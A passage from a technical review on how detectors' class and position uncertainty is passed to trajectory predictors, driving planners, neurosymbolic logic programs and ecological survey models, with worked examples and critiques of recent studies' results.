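A predictor can also allow for errors in an object's measured position. Many tracking programs estimate the likely size of these errors, but most predictors use only the best estimate of the position. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that adding the uncertainty to Trajectron++'s inputs did not by itself change the uncertainty of its predictions.

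They blame the training objective, negative log-likelihood (NLL), which rewards the network for giving a high probability to the path that the object actually took. The reward is greatest when the network puts all its probability on exactly the right position. This explanation is incomplete, because NLL is a proper scoring rule, so an overconfident network should lose more on its mistakes than it gains elsewhere. Trajectron++ was still strongly overconfident in practice.

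Their solution was to add a penalty when the predicted spread differs from the tracker's uncertainty. The penalty is the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. For two normal distributions with the same centre and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

D = ½ ln[(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂)]

If the tracker's standard deviation is 0.5 m and the predictor's is 0.1 m, the penalty is 0.48. It falls to zero when the two are equal.

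In a test with a real detector and tracker on the nuScenes recordings, the new method reduced the average error in a vehicle's position predicted three seconds ahead from 3.66 m to 3.09 m. It also made the predictions less overconfident. A region that should have contained 86% of the true positions contained 15% of them with Trajectron++ and 55% with the new method.

Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the penalty. A version trained with the penalty in place of the usual reward had an error of 3.13 m, and its region contained almost exactly the right share of true positions. But its NLL was much worse, so it was not better overall. On pedestrian data with simulated tracking errors, the new method improved calibration but had a slightly larger final error than Trajectron++ (1.16 m versus 1.13 m).

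HAICU's predictions responded to class uncertainty without an added penalty. This is probably because an object's class helps predict its motion, so the ordinary training objective already rewards the network for using the class.

### A closed-loop driving test

More accurate predictions do not necessarily make a car drive better. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested HAICU and Trajectron++ with the same planner in nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from real recordings. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning the car followed its own plan, other vehicles reacted to it, and the effects of a mistake carried over to later steps. A third predictor assumed every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction.

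The planner keeps the car away from an ellipse that should contain the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, plus a margin for the size of the two vehicles. If the errors have the same spread in every direction and the chosen probability is 95%, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 2.45 standard deviations. A predicted standard deviation of 0.5 m gives a radius of 1.2 m, and one of 2 m gives 4.9 m. If the predicted uncertainty is too small, the car may pass too close to others, and if it is too large, the car may have no room to proceed.

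These are the results when the car planned eight seconds ahead:

| Measure | Constant velocity | Trajectron++ | HAICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score (higher is better) | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| Progress compared with the expert driver | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Time to collision, in seconds | 1.69 | 1.19 | 2.52 |
| NLL of predicted paths (lower is better) | 1,720 | 3.29 | 1.95 |
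| Average error of the best of five predicted paths, in metres | 3.87 | 4.71 | 5.70 |

The ± figures are standard errors. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over the constant-velocity predictor could be. When the car planned three seconds ahead, HAICU scored 0.72, constant velocity 0.70 and Trajectron++ 0.64, and none of the differences was clear.

Shah and colleagues' experiment does not show that passing on class uncertainty helps a car handle complex situations, as they conclude, because nuPlan supplies no class probabilities. HAICU learned from probabilities when it trained on PUP, but it received no uncertain classes while driving in the simulation. HAICU's shared weights also distinguish it from the other predictor, although Shah and colleagues describe the use of class uncertainty as the only difference. In the original test on PUP, the shared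 weights accounted for more of the improvement than the probabilities did. Isolating the effect of the probabilities would require a simulation with a real or realistic detector, in which the same HAICU network received full probabilities in some runs and one-hot labels in others. Shah and colleagues say that a next step is to add a perception system that estimates class uncertainty.

They also attribute HAICU's success to better calibration, but their own measurements do not consistently support this. The expected calibration error (ECE) here measures the predicted positions, not the classes:

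| Test | Trajectron++ ECE | HAICU ECE | Trajectron++ NLL | HAICU NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUP, 3 seconds | 0.16 | 0.20 | −1.14 | −1.48 |
| PUP, 8 seconds | 0.16 | 0.14 | 3.20 | 1.72 |
| nuPlan, 3 seconds | 0.17 | 0.19 | −1.50 | −1.68 |
| nuPlan, 8 seconds | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.29 | 1.95 |

HAICU had the better NLL in all four tests but the better ECE in only one. NLL rewards precision as well as calibration, so HAICU's advantage may come from narrower distributions rather than better-calibrated ones.

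NLL does not reliably predict how well the car drives, either. The constant-velocity predictor had by far the worst NLL, because it gave every position the same tiny uncertainty, a standard deviation of 0.14 m, but it led to a much better driving score than Trajectron++. The constant-velocity predictor also had the lowest average position error of the three over eight seconds, which suggests that many of the vehicles in nuPlan keep a nearly constant speed and direction. Three predictors are too few to establish which measure of prediction quality matters most for planning.

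### Scaling the predicted uncertainty

Shah and colleagues also multiplied the predicted variances by a fixed factor before passing them to the planner. A factor of 1/4 halves the standard deviations, and a factor of 4 doubles them. These are the driving scores, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.06:

| Factor | HAICU | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
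| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both predictors did worse when the planner received much larger uncertainties. HAICU did best with its variances cut to a third. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that its predictions are too cautious, but the gain over the unscaled version is within the margin of error. Trajectron++'s overall score falls about as steadily as HAICU's, although they describe its response to scaling as erratic.

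Reducing the variances may improve the score even if the original predictions were calibrated, by offsetting the planner's tendency to exclude too much area. The forbidden area can be much larger than the chosen level of safety requires, although Shah and colleagues describe it as the smallest that guarantees that level. Suppose two vehicles collide if their centres are within 5 m lengthwise and 2 m sideways, and the predicted position has a standard deviation of 12 m in each direction. The chance of a collision is then at most about 4% wherever the car goes, so a 95% guarantee would require no forbidden area. The planner would still exclude a circle with a radius of 29 m, plus the margin for the vehicles.

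This bias does not fully explain why Trajectron++ did so badly. Its average spread in the eight-second test corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 m, compared with 0.95 m for HAICU. Dividing its variances by four removes most of that difference but raised the driving score only from 0.56 to 0.58. The shape or location of its predictions probably matters too. In one scene, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a vehicle behind the car might turn right, while HAICU did.

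The unscaled scores also differ from those in the main test. HAICU scored 0.73 in the scaling test and 0.79 when planning eight seconds ahead in the main test, while Trajectron++ scored 0.56 in the scaling test and 0.64 when planning three seconds ahead in the main test. Whichever horizon the scaling test used, at least one system's score changed by 0.06 or more between runs, which is about the size of HAICU's lead over constant velocity.

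### Does end-to-end driving make class probabilities unnecessary?

In all these methods, one program detects objects and passes them to another. An end-to-end system instead trains perception, prediction and planning together, so that a single network turns camera images into a planned path. This reduces manual engineering, and training can adjust every part to improve the driving. Such a system can also avoid the problem of discarded probabilities if its planner receives thousands of internal features instead of a list of labelled objects. Those features can contain information about an ambiguous figure without a separate probability for "pedestrian" or "cyclist".

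Training everything together removes the hand-off between programs, but it does not guarantee that the network will learn to represent uncertainty well or use it. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, argue that current end-to-end systems treat their perception outputs as fully reliable, and give examples in which a system confidently planned a path off the road.

Hidden uncertainty is also hard to inspect. In the HAICU paper, Ivanovic and colleagues point out that their explicit class probabilities allow "what-if" tests, such as changing a car's class to pedestrian and seeing how the prediction changes. Similarly, when the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, it could work out how reclassification affected the prediction because Uber's software recorded a class and a predicted path at each step. An end-to-end system would need extra outputs to provide a comparable record.

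SUPER-AD represents some uncertainty explicitly within an end-to-end system. It turns camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above and estimates the class of every pixel, such as road or lane centre. For each class, it predicts a logit and a standard deviation for that logit. It then adds random noise with that standard deviation to each logit many times, applies a softmax each time and averages the results.

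Averaging makes doubtful predictions less extreme. Suppose there are two classes, drivable and not drivable, and the logit for drivable is higher by 2. An ordinary softmax gives drivable a probability of 0.88. If the difference between the logits has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability is about 0.72.

SUPER-AD adds up the probabilities of all the drivable classes to get a total p, computes its entropy H in bits, and gives the pixel a safety score:

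S = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H

The safety score S is 0.95 for a pixel with p = 0.99, 0.71 for one with p = 0.9, and 0.50 for one with p = 0.6. The planner proposes several paths, rejects any that cross an area classified as not drivable, and weights each remaining path by its lowest safety score. The entropy term changes how much the safety score counts relative to the planner's other preferences, but not which of two paths has the higher score, because S always rises with p.

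Ryu and colleagues tested the system on difficult and safety-critical scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real driving recordings. The scores, out of 100, reward safe driving, progress and comfort:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Camera network without the map-based scoring | 59.7 |
| With the map but no uncertainty | 66.6 |
| With the map and its uncertainty | 69.2 |
| With the map, its uncertainty and a training rule for following lanes | 69.7 |

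Adding the map raised the score by 6.9 points, and adding its uncertainty raised it by another 2.6. A version that estimated uncertainty about road boundaries drawn as lines scored only 59.0, so how a system represents uncertainty seems to matter. On the full set of test scenes, SUPER-AD scored 84.3, barely above DiffusionDrive's 84.0. DiffusionDrive uses a laser scanner as well as cameras, and SUPER-AD's planner is based on its design.

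This comparison isolates the effect of uncertainty better than the closed-loop study of HAICU, because the two middle rows differ in whether the map includes uncertainty. But Ryu and colleagues give no standard errors, and other road users in NAVSIM do not react to the car. The map's uncertainty is about where the car can drive, so SUPER-AD would still need a separate estimate to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist.

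## How can models learn and count from labels that are only probable?

A program that reasons about detected objects can weight every possible combination of labels by its probability, instead of trusting the top label for each object. The same calculation lets a recogniser learn from a final answer, such as a count, when nobody has labelled the individual objects, but it may learn wrong labels that happen to give right answers. In wildlife surveys and similar studies, researchers can correct for errors in machine labels, but they nearly always need some human labels from the same study.

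### Adding up the possible labels

A probabilistic logic program consists of facts with probabilities and rules that connect them. ProbLog is an established language for writing such programs. To answer a query q, it considers every possible world w, meaning every way of settling the uncertain facts, and adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which q is true:

P(q) = Σ_w P(w) × [q is true in w]

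The bracket is 1 if q is true in that world and 0 if it is not.

Suppose a detector finds two road users. It gives A probabilities of 0.6 for pedestrian and 0.4 for cyclist, and gives B 0.3 and 0.7. The query is whether the image contains exactly one cyclist:

| A | B | Probability | Exactly one cyclist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | No |
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Yes |
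| Cyclist | Pedestrian | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Yes |
| Cyclist | Cyclist | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | No |

The answer is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. A program that received only the top labels would report exactly one cyclist with certainty.

The same sum can include existence probabilities. If B is real with probability 0.8, the probability that B is the only cyclist is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336. A can now be the only cyclist either because B is a false detection or because B is real but not a cyclist, so that probability is 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.176. The probability of exactly one cyclist is therefore about 0.51.

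Multiplying the probabilities for A and B assumes that they are independent given the image. This assumption fails for two people travelling together, because if one is a cyclist, the other probably is too.

### Learning from the final answer

Suppose we know that the image contains exactly one cyclist, but not which object it is. The model gives this count a probability of 0.54, so training can use it by minimising its negative log-likelihood, −ln 0.54 = 0.62. Given this count, the probability that A is the pedestrian and B the cyclist is 0.42 / 0.54 = 0.78. Each training step therefore raises A's pedestrian probability from 0.6 towards 0.78, and B's cyclist probability from 0.7 towards 0.78.

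Oldenhof, Moreau and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Knowledge Transfer with Probabilistic Logical Reasoning for Object Detection*, used this method to teach an existing detector new classes. Their system, ProbKT, accepts any fact about an image that a logic program can express, such as a count for each class or "at least four cats". For a drawing of a molecule, the chemical formula gives the number of each kind of atom. The sum can have many terms, since ten different labels can be assigned to ten boxes in about 3.6 million ways. A faster version keeps only the most probable assignment. In the two-object example, it would treat A as definitely a pedestrian, which is the same as using a one-hot label.

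ProbKT starts with a detector that can already draw boxes. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) removes that requirement. Its system, DeepObjectLog, splits an image into a fixed number of candidate objects, called slots, and estimates the probability that each one exists and the probability of each class it could belong to. ProbLog then sums over the possibilities for both existence and class. The network is also trained to reconstruct the image from its slots.

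In the main test, each image contained up to three handwritten digits and the only label was their sum. These are the percentages of correct sums:

| Method | Familiar digit combinations | New combinations | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 79.9 | 3.4 | 22.2 | 13.2 |
| Slots with a transformer, no logic | 95.2 | 52.3 | 50.1 | 18.4 |
| Logic without slots | 90.7 | 35.8 | – | – |
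| DeepObjectLog | 94.3 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 44.1 |

The logic had an advantage over the transformer only on new combinations, where memorising which pictures go with which sums is of little use. Handwritten digits are much easier to tell apart than road users at dusk, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on street scenes.

### Making the sum fast enough

Fifteen digits have 10^15 possible combinations of labels. *DOLPHIN* (Naik, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by merging combinations that give the same intermediate result. After two digits, it stores the probabilities of 19 possible sums instead of 100 pairs. Adding 15 digits this way takes 9,590 multiplications.

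Dolphin trained on the 15-digit task in 157 seconds, while Scallop, an earlier system, took about two hours. Naik and colleagues ran 13 benchmarks with text, images and video. Dolphin was the most accurate general-purpose system on 11 of them, and Scallop was slightly better on the other two, which involve inferring family relationships from text. Dolphin's lead on the hardest tasks came partly from the ten-hour time limit, because some slower systems ran out of time before they finished learning.

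None of the benchmarks used an object detector, but Naik and colleagues show how to use one. If Faster R-CNN gives one box a 0.8 probability of containing a person and a surrounding box a 0.9 probability of containing a car, the probability that a person is in a car is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This calculation treats the positions of the boxes as certain.

Dolphin's simplest setting adds the probabilities of alternatives and caps the total at 1, which is correct only if no two alternatives can both be true. If two independent detections each have a 0.6 chance of being a pedestrian, the chance that at least one is a pedestrian is 0.84, but the capped sum is 1. Another setting tracks the few most probable ways to reach each answer. The simplest setting was 72 percentage points more accurate on digit sums, while the other was 42 points more accurate on handwritten formulas, so users need to choose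 the setting that suits their program.

### Learning a rule from uncertain detections

In these systems a person writes the rules. Hillerström and Burghouts (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation*, instead searched for a rule that separates two sets of images. They ran Grounding DINO on photographs from COCO and gave their system, Propper, eight images that showed a person next to a car and eight that did not. Propper uses the detection probabilities to score candidate rules, whereas Popper, the system it builds on, needs a cutoff to turn each probability into a true or false fact.

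Propper reached an F1 score of 0.947, averaged over five runs with different training images. Popper scored between 0.320 and 0.596, depending on the cutoff (0.3, 0.4 or 0.5). This is one of the clearest comparisons between keeping and discarding detection probabilities, although it is small. Popper found no rule in one of its five runs at the best cutoff and scored zero. Its other four runs averaged 0.745, so about 40% of the gap with Propper comes from that one failure.

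Propper's best rule for "a person next to a car" was "a person is on a car", which scored a perfect 1.0 on the photographs but would mislead anyone who took it literally. It probably scored so well because the program computes "on" from the positions of flat boxes, and the box of a person standing beside a car often overlaps the car's.

### Right answers from wrong labels

A recogniser that learns from final answers can make the same kind of mistake with its labels. Suppose it calls every pedestrian a cyclist and vice versa. In the two-object example, the probability of exactly one cyclist is still 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54. Training cannot reveal the swap if every image contains one of each, but an image with two cyclists would reveal it.

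*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut and gives the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that confuses the two still produces the correct action every time, so the confusion does not raise its training loss. The error becomes dangerous when another rule, such as one that allows a right turn on red, uses the same labels.

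DeepObjectLog shows the problem. On new combinations of digits, it got 90% of the sums right but only 65% of the object labels. Some of the label errors may come from the program itself. In Colamonaco and colleagues' example program, an empty slot counts as zero, so the sum is the same with or without a handwritten 0 in the image.

The independence assumption discourages class probabilities from revealing the ambiguity. Suppose a recogniser is given that exactly one of two objects, A and B, is a cyclist, but has no evidence about which. It should give a probability of 0.5 to "only A" and 0.5 to "only B", but independent probabilities cannot express this. If each object has a 0.5 chance of being a cyclist, each of the four possible combinations has a probability of 0.25, so "exactly one cyclist" gets only 0.5. It gets a probability of 1 only if the recogniser gives one object a probability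 of 1 and the other 0, so training rewards a confident guess.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that models with this assumption can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of labels. According to *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), the vast majority of systems that combine neural networks with logic make the assumption, because it speeds up the sum. A confident label from such a system is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. It is safer to check some object labels by hand, and to find out before training whether the task permits shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a set of benchmarks, RSBench, that includes a formal procedure for this.

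### Training a detector on its own labels

In self-training, a detector runs on unlabelled images, keeps the detections that score above a high cutoff, and trains on them as if a person had labelled them. The process can then repeat. Developers use self-training to adapt a detector to a new city, camera or kind of weather.

The success of training a detector on its own confident predictions depends on calibration. Suppose 100 images show similar dim, upright figures, 60 of them pedestrians and 40 cyclists, and a prediction becomes a training label only if its probability is at least 0.9. A calibrated detector gives each figure a 0.6 probability of being a pedestrian, so none becomes a training label. An overconfident detector gives each one 0.95, so all 100 enter the training set as pedestrians, including the 40 cyclists. Training on these labels moves the probability closer to 1, so the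 detector still mislabels the 40 cyclists and no cutoff will remove them.

Using the class probabilities as training targets avoids this spiral. A detector that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and then trains on them will keep giving the same probabilities. But it also learns nothing new, because its own output contains no information that it lacked. New information has to come from elsewhere, such as a clearer view of the same object or a known fact about the image. ProbKT, by Oldenhof and colleagues, uses known facts. After each round, it adds its own labels for an image to the training set only if they agree with what is known about that image. If an image is known to contain one pedestrian and one cyclist, ProbKT rejects a labelling with two pedestrians, but it would still accept one that swapped the pedestrian and the cyclist.

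Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) describe the same feedback loop in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, their review of work on moving detectors between domains. Noisy labels distort what the detector learns, and the distorted detector produces noisier labels. They add that self-training can amplify flaws in the original human labels, such as loosely drawn boxes. It also can't recover an object for which the detector proposes no box, however good its classifier becomes. They list low calibration error in the new domain as one condition for successful adaptation. A correction fitted in the old domain may not keep that error low, as Kuzucu and colleagues' test with a different dataset showed.

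### Correcting a total for known error rates

Many users of machine labels only want a total, such as the share of camera-trap images that contain deer. Suppose the true share, or prevalence, is 5%. The detector finds 90% of the deer (its sensitivity) and reports a deer in 4% of the images without one (its false-positive rate). The apparent prevalence is then

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.083

The detector reports 8.3%, two-thirds too high, because images without deer are so common that their few false alarms nearly equal the real finds. Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

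true prevalence = (apparent prevalence − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.083 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.05

The correction depends on accurate values for both rates. If wind and shadows at one site raise the false-positive rate to 6%, the apparent prevalence is 10.2% and the "corrected" figure is 7.2%. Estimating the rates also adds uncertainty that labelling more images by machine cannot remove. If people check 500 images without deer and find 20 false alarms, the margin of error on the false-positive rate alone means the true prevalence could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

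Error rates vary between sites. Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Thresholds*, used two YOLOv5 models together to find wallabies and pademelons in camera-trap images from King Island, Tasmania, and checked the results by hand. The models found 54% of the animals on average, but over 74% at five sites and under 40% at five others. If a site had 100 animals, a correction based on the average would give an estimate of 137 where the models found 74% of them, and 74 where they found 40%. Differences between the two sites' corrected counts would then mostly reflect how well the detector worked at each site.

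### How a cutoff changes a wildlife estimate

Anschau and colleagues also tested whether a cutoff could replace the manual check. They recorded whether each site had any detection in each week, 194 records in all, and used a statistical model to estimate the number of animals. The estimate from the manually checked records was 142.

| Cutoff | Records that match the manual check | False alarms | Misses | Estimated animals |
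|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 90% | 15 | 5 | 241 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 8 | 18 | 181 |
| 0.75 | 86% | 4 | 24 | 148 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 3 | 27 | 117 |

The most accurate records gave the worst estimate. False alarms distorted it more than misses did, because the model allows for missed animals but treats every detection as real.

Anschau and colleagues suggest that a cutoff of 0.75 might make the manual check unnecessary. The evidence for this is weak, because they needed the manual check to identify 0.75 as the best setting. All four results also fall within the manual estimate's 95% interval of 63 to 254. The setting is unlikely to carry over to other detectors, because their system averages the scores of two models. An animal that only one model detects can score at most 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.75 keeps only animals that both models detect. The same cutoff on a single detector would not require a second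 detection.

Imperfect labels don't always change the conclusion. *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference about predator-prey co-occurrence* (2021) studied lynx and their prey in France, and found similar patterns with machine labels and true labels.

### Adding up probabilities

Summing calibrated probabilities avoids the cutoff and gives the right expected total as long as the class frequencies stay the same. Suppose the developers of the same deer detector calibrated it at a site where 20% of images contained deer. An image with a detection then has a 0.85 probability of containing a deer, and an image without one has a probability of 0.025. At that site, the probabilities average to the correct 20%.

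At a new site with deer in 5% of images, the detector reports a deer in 8.3% of images. Averaging its probabilities gives 0.083 × 0.85 + 0.917 × 0.025, or about 9.4%, which is nearly double the true figure and less accurate than counting the detections. The estimate is too high because the probabilities still include the old prior of 20%.

If deer and empty scenes look the same at both sites, the user can correct this without new labels. The user takes 9.4% as the new prior, recalculates each probability by Bayes' rule and averages again, which gives 6.8%. A second round gives 5.8%, and further rounds approach 5%. But if the new site has different vegetation or lighting, the error rates have probably changed too, and the process will settle on a wrong figure without warning.

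### Occupancy models that use scores

Ecologists use occupancy models to estimate which sites a species uses. These models separate the probability that the species occupies a site from the probability that a survey of an occupied site detects it. Standard versions assume that every detection is real. This is risky with machine labels, because a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of producing at least one false detection in 100 empty images. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* warns that such errors inflate occupancy estimates and can distort conclusions about habitat.

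Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, give the classifier's scores to the model directly. Their method, ACORN, fits one bell curve to the scores of images with the species and another to the scores of images without it. The ratio of the two curves at a given score, R, shows how strongly that score favours the species. If p is the chance that a survey of an occupied site records the species, each score multiplies the odds that the site is occupied by

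1 − p + p × R

Suppose the odds of occupancy start at 2 to 3, a probability of 0.40, and p is 0.3. A score with R = 10 multiplies the odds by 3.7 and raises the probability to 0.71. Three later scores with R = 0.1 each multiply the odds by 0.73, and together they lower the probability to 0.49. Under a standard model, a single detection above the cutoff would have made occupancy certain.

ACORN also chooses which images an expert should check, preferring those likely to change the ecological conclusions. Haucke and colleagues tested it on camera-trap images of 25 species, using existing human labels in place of the expert. They measured how closely its occupancy estimates, site rankings and habitat effects agreed with those of a model that had every human label, where 1 is perfect agreement. Before any review, agreement was 0.886 with the scores and 0.422 without them. The 0.422 is a poor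 baseline because a model with no scores or reviews has almost no information. Thresholded machine labels would have been a fairer comparison, but Haucke and colleagues did not include them.

The results for expert time are more convincing. For the typical species, the occupancy estimates reached an agreement of 0.95 after 50 reviews with ACORN, 125 when the expert checked the highest-scoring images, and 375 when the expert checked images at random. Each review covers a day of images from one camera. Haucke and colleagues estimate that 50 reviews take 3.5 hours, compared with 125.4 hours to check everything.

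Scores without human labels can still mislead. *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on sound recordings of howler monkeys in Belize. Extensive checking had confirmed monkeys at 32 of 58 sites, a proportion of 0.55.

| Model | Human-checked recordings | Estimated occupancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
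| Score-based | None | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) |
| Score-based | Ten highest-scoring per site | 0.53 (0.39–0.66) |
| Standard | Ten highest-scoring per site | 0.57 (0.39–0.73) |

Once people had checked ten recordings per site, which took 15 minutes in total, the standard model did about as well without the scores as with them. Katsis and colleagues attribute this to an accurate classifier and a loud, easily detected species. Scores probably help more when sightings are rare or the classifier is poor.

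Haucke and colleagues suggest why the estimate was high without checks. Earlier score-based models fit the score curves and the occupancy estimates together, so a mistake in one can distort the other. In their data, even recordings labelled as lacking the species tended to score higher at occupied sites, which breaks the assumption that all empty recordings follow one curve. ACORN fits the curves separately to prevent this feedback, which helped most when there were few reviews.

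### Using the whole list of class probabilities

Occupancy models need only one score per image, but *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (Cohen, Schliep and colleagues, 2026) uses the full list of class probabilities to study the health of deer in North Carolina. A network gave each image a probability for each of five body-condition scores, from very thin to plump. It processed 104,464 images in 40 minutes, which would have taken people more than five months. People scored 92 of the images.

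Their model treats each deer's true condition as unknown and learns the network's typical outputs for each condition, as the Dirichlet models for repeated views do. It also allows for mistakes by the human scorers.

Cohen and colleagues compared this approach with common shortcuts on 100 simulated datasets. The table shows how often each one detected a weak environmental effect that was really there:

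| Data used | Effect detected |
|---|---|
| Top labels with a probability of at least 0.75 | 74% |
| Top labels with a probability of at least 0.99 | 60% |
| Human labels for 10% of images, no machine labels | 51% |
| Full class probabilities, no human labels | 94% |
| Full class probabilities and human labels for 10% of images | 98% |

Raising the cutoff made the results worse, because the cleaner labels did not make up for the lost data. Most of the gain came from using the full class probabilities, not from the human labels. But the test favoured the new model, because Cohen and colleagues generated the data according to its assumptions. Some of the difference also arose because the top-label method treated its labels as error-free.

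On the real images, a simpler model with a cutoff of 0.9 discarded 30% of the image sequences and found no effect of green, open habitat on the deer's condition. The full model found that deer in such habitat were healthier, as ecologists would expect. Nobody knows the true size of the effect, so this result supports the method but doesn't prove it right. The model also treats the images in a sequence, taken about a second apart, as independent, so it probably double-counts their evidence.

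### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones and needs no model of how the classifier makes its errors. To estimate a prevalence, it takes the average machine label over a large set of images and corrects it with a random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

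In the deer example, the machine average is 8.3%. If people label 500 further images and find deer in 5.0% of them, while the machine average on those images is also 8.3%, the correction is −3.3 points and the estimate is 5.0%. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average, even if the classifier is badly calibrated, because the labelled sample measures the classifier's error directly.

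The gain in precision depends on what the classifier passes on. With 10,000 machine-labelled images and 500 human-labelled ones, the standard errors are:

| Machine output | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None, human labels only | 0.97 |
| Yes-or-no labels | 0.96 |
| Calibrated probabilities | 0.73 |

The yes-or-no labels barely help here, because for a rare animal a 4% false-positive rate adds nearly as much noise as the machine labels remove. Calibrated probabilities are more useful because they give an image with a detection a 0.54 chance of containing a deer instead of treating the deer as certain. Without these probabilities, people would need to label about 800 to 900 images, rather than 500, to get the same precision.

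In the survey counts that Anschau and colleagues published, the machine and human records agreed 86% of the time with a cutoff of 0.75. Based on these counts, prediction-powered inference would reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate the share of records with an animal by only about 3%, even with unlimited machine labels. With no cutoff, agreement was 90% and the reduction would be about 27%. Both agreement rates are only slightly above the 84% that a detector would have reached by always reporting an animal, since 84% of the records contained one.

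Haucke and colleagues point out that standard prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled images to be representative of the whole set. The images ACORN chooses are not representative, and neither are the ten highest-scoring recordings per site in the howler monkey study. A team that wants to use its human labels both ways should set aside a random sample before choosing images to review.

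## What happens in unfamiliar conditions, with unknown objects or under attack?

A detector's class probabilities can mislead a downstream model even after careful calibration on familiar images. Fog or darkness can change how known objects look, an object can belong to no class on the detector's list, and an attacker can alter an image to change the scores. In recent tests with bad weather and unknown objects, the main failure was that the detector reported nothing, which leaves no probabilities to correct. Methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty multiply the computation needed and have so far given little warning of these failures.

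### When calibration survives a change of conditions

A score correction fitted on one set of images sometimes works on another. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the exact condition for covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the mix of images changes but the right answer for any given image does not. For each score s, take all the images x that receive it and average the true probability of the class y. Calibration carries over if and only if that average is the same in the old and new conditions:

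E_old[P(y | x) | s] = E_new[P(y | x) | s]

A score of 0.7 is right on average if equal numbers of near and distant detections receive it, and 90% of the near ones and 50% of the distant ones are real. On a long straight road where three-quarters of these detections are distant, only 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 60% are real. The mix would not matter if 70% of each group were real. Distant objects usually have smaller boxes, so correcting scores by box size gives some protection against this kind of shift.

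Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss that uses unlabelled images from the new conditions. An extra output layer estimates the true class probabilities, and the loss penalises differences between old and new images that receive the same score. The extra layer learns only from labelled images from the old conditions, so its estimates may be poor in the new ones. Another limitation is that the method is for classifiers, whereas a detector can also miss objects.

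Two results from Kuzucu and colleagues show that the effect of recalibration depends on the type of shift. Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 made a COCO detector's calibration worse, but fitting it on clear images cut the localisation-aware error LaECE0 on Foggy Cityscapes from 18.5 to 10.0. Foggy Cityscapes adds computer-generated fog to ordinary Cityscapes photographs, so the streets, camera and labelling rules stay the same. Real fog in another city would be a harder test. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that the fog still made the boxes less accurate, which no score correction can repair.

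### Low calibration error with many missed people

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving recordings, and tested them on ACDC, a Swiss collection with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Relative to clear days, average precision fell by 50–63% at night, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and at most 3% in fog.

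The table compares the detector's performance on clear days and at night. The ECE covers cars, buses, trucks and people together, while precision and recall are for people only. Recall is the share of real people that the detector reports.

| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, night | Precision, clear | Precision, night | Recall, clear | Recall, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 69% | 73% | 45% | 25% |
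| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 74% | 78% | 54% | 32% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 75% | 74% | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 35% | 31% | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 34% | 35% | 55% | 31% |

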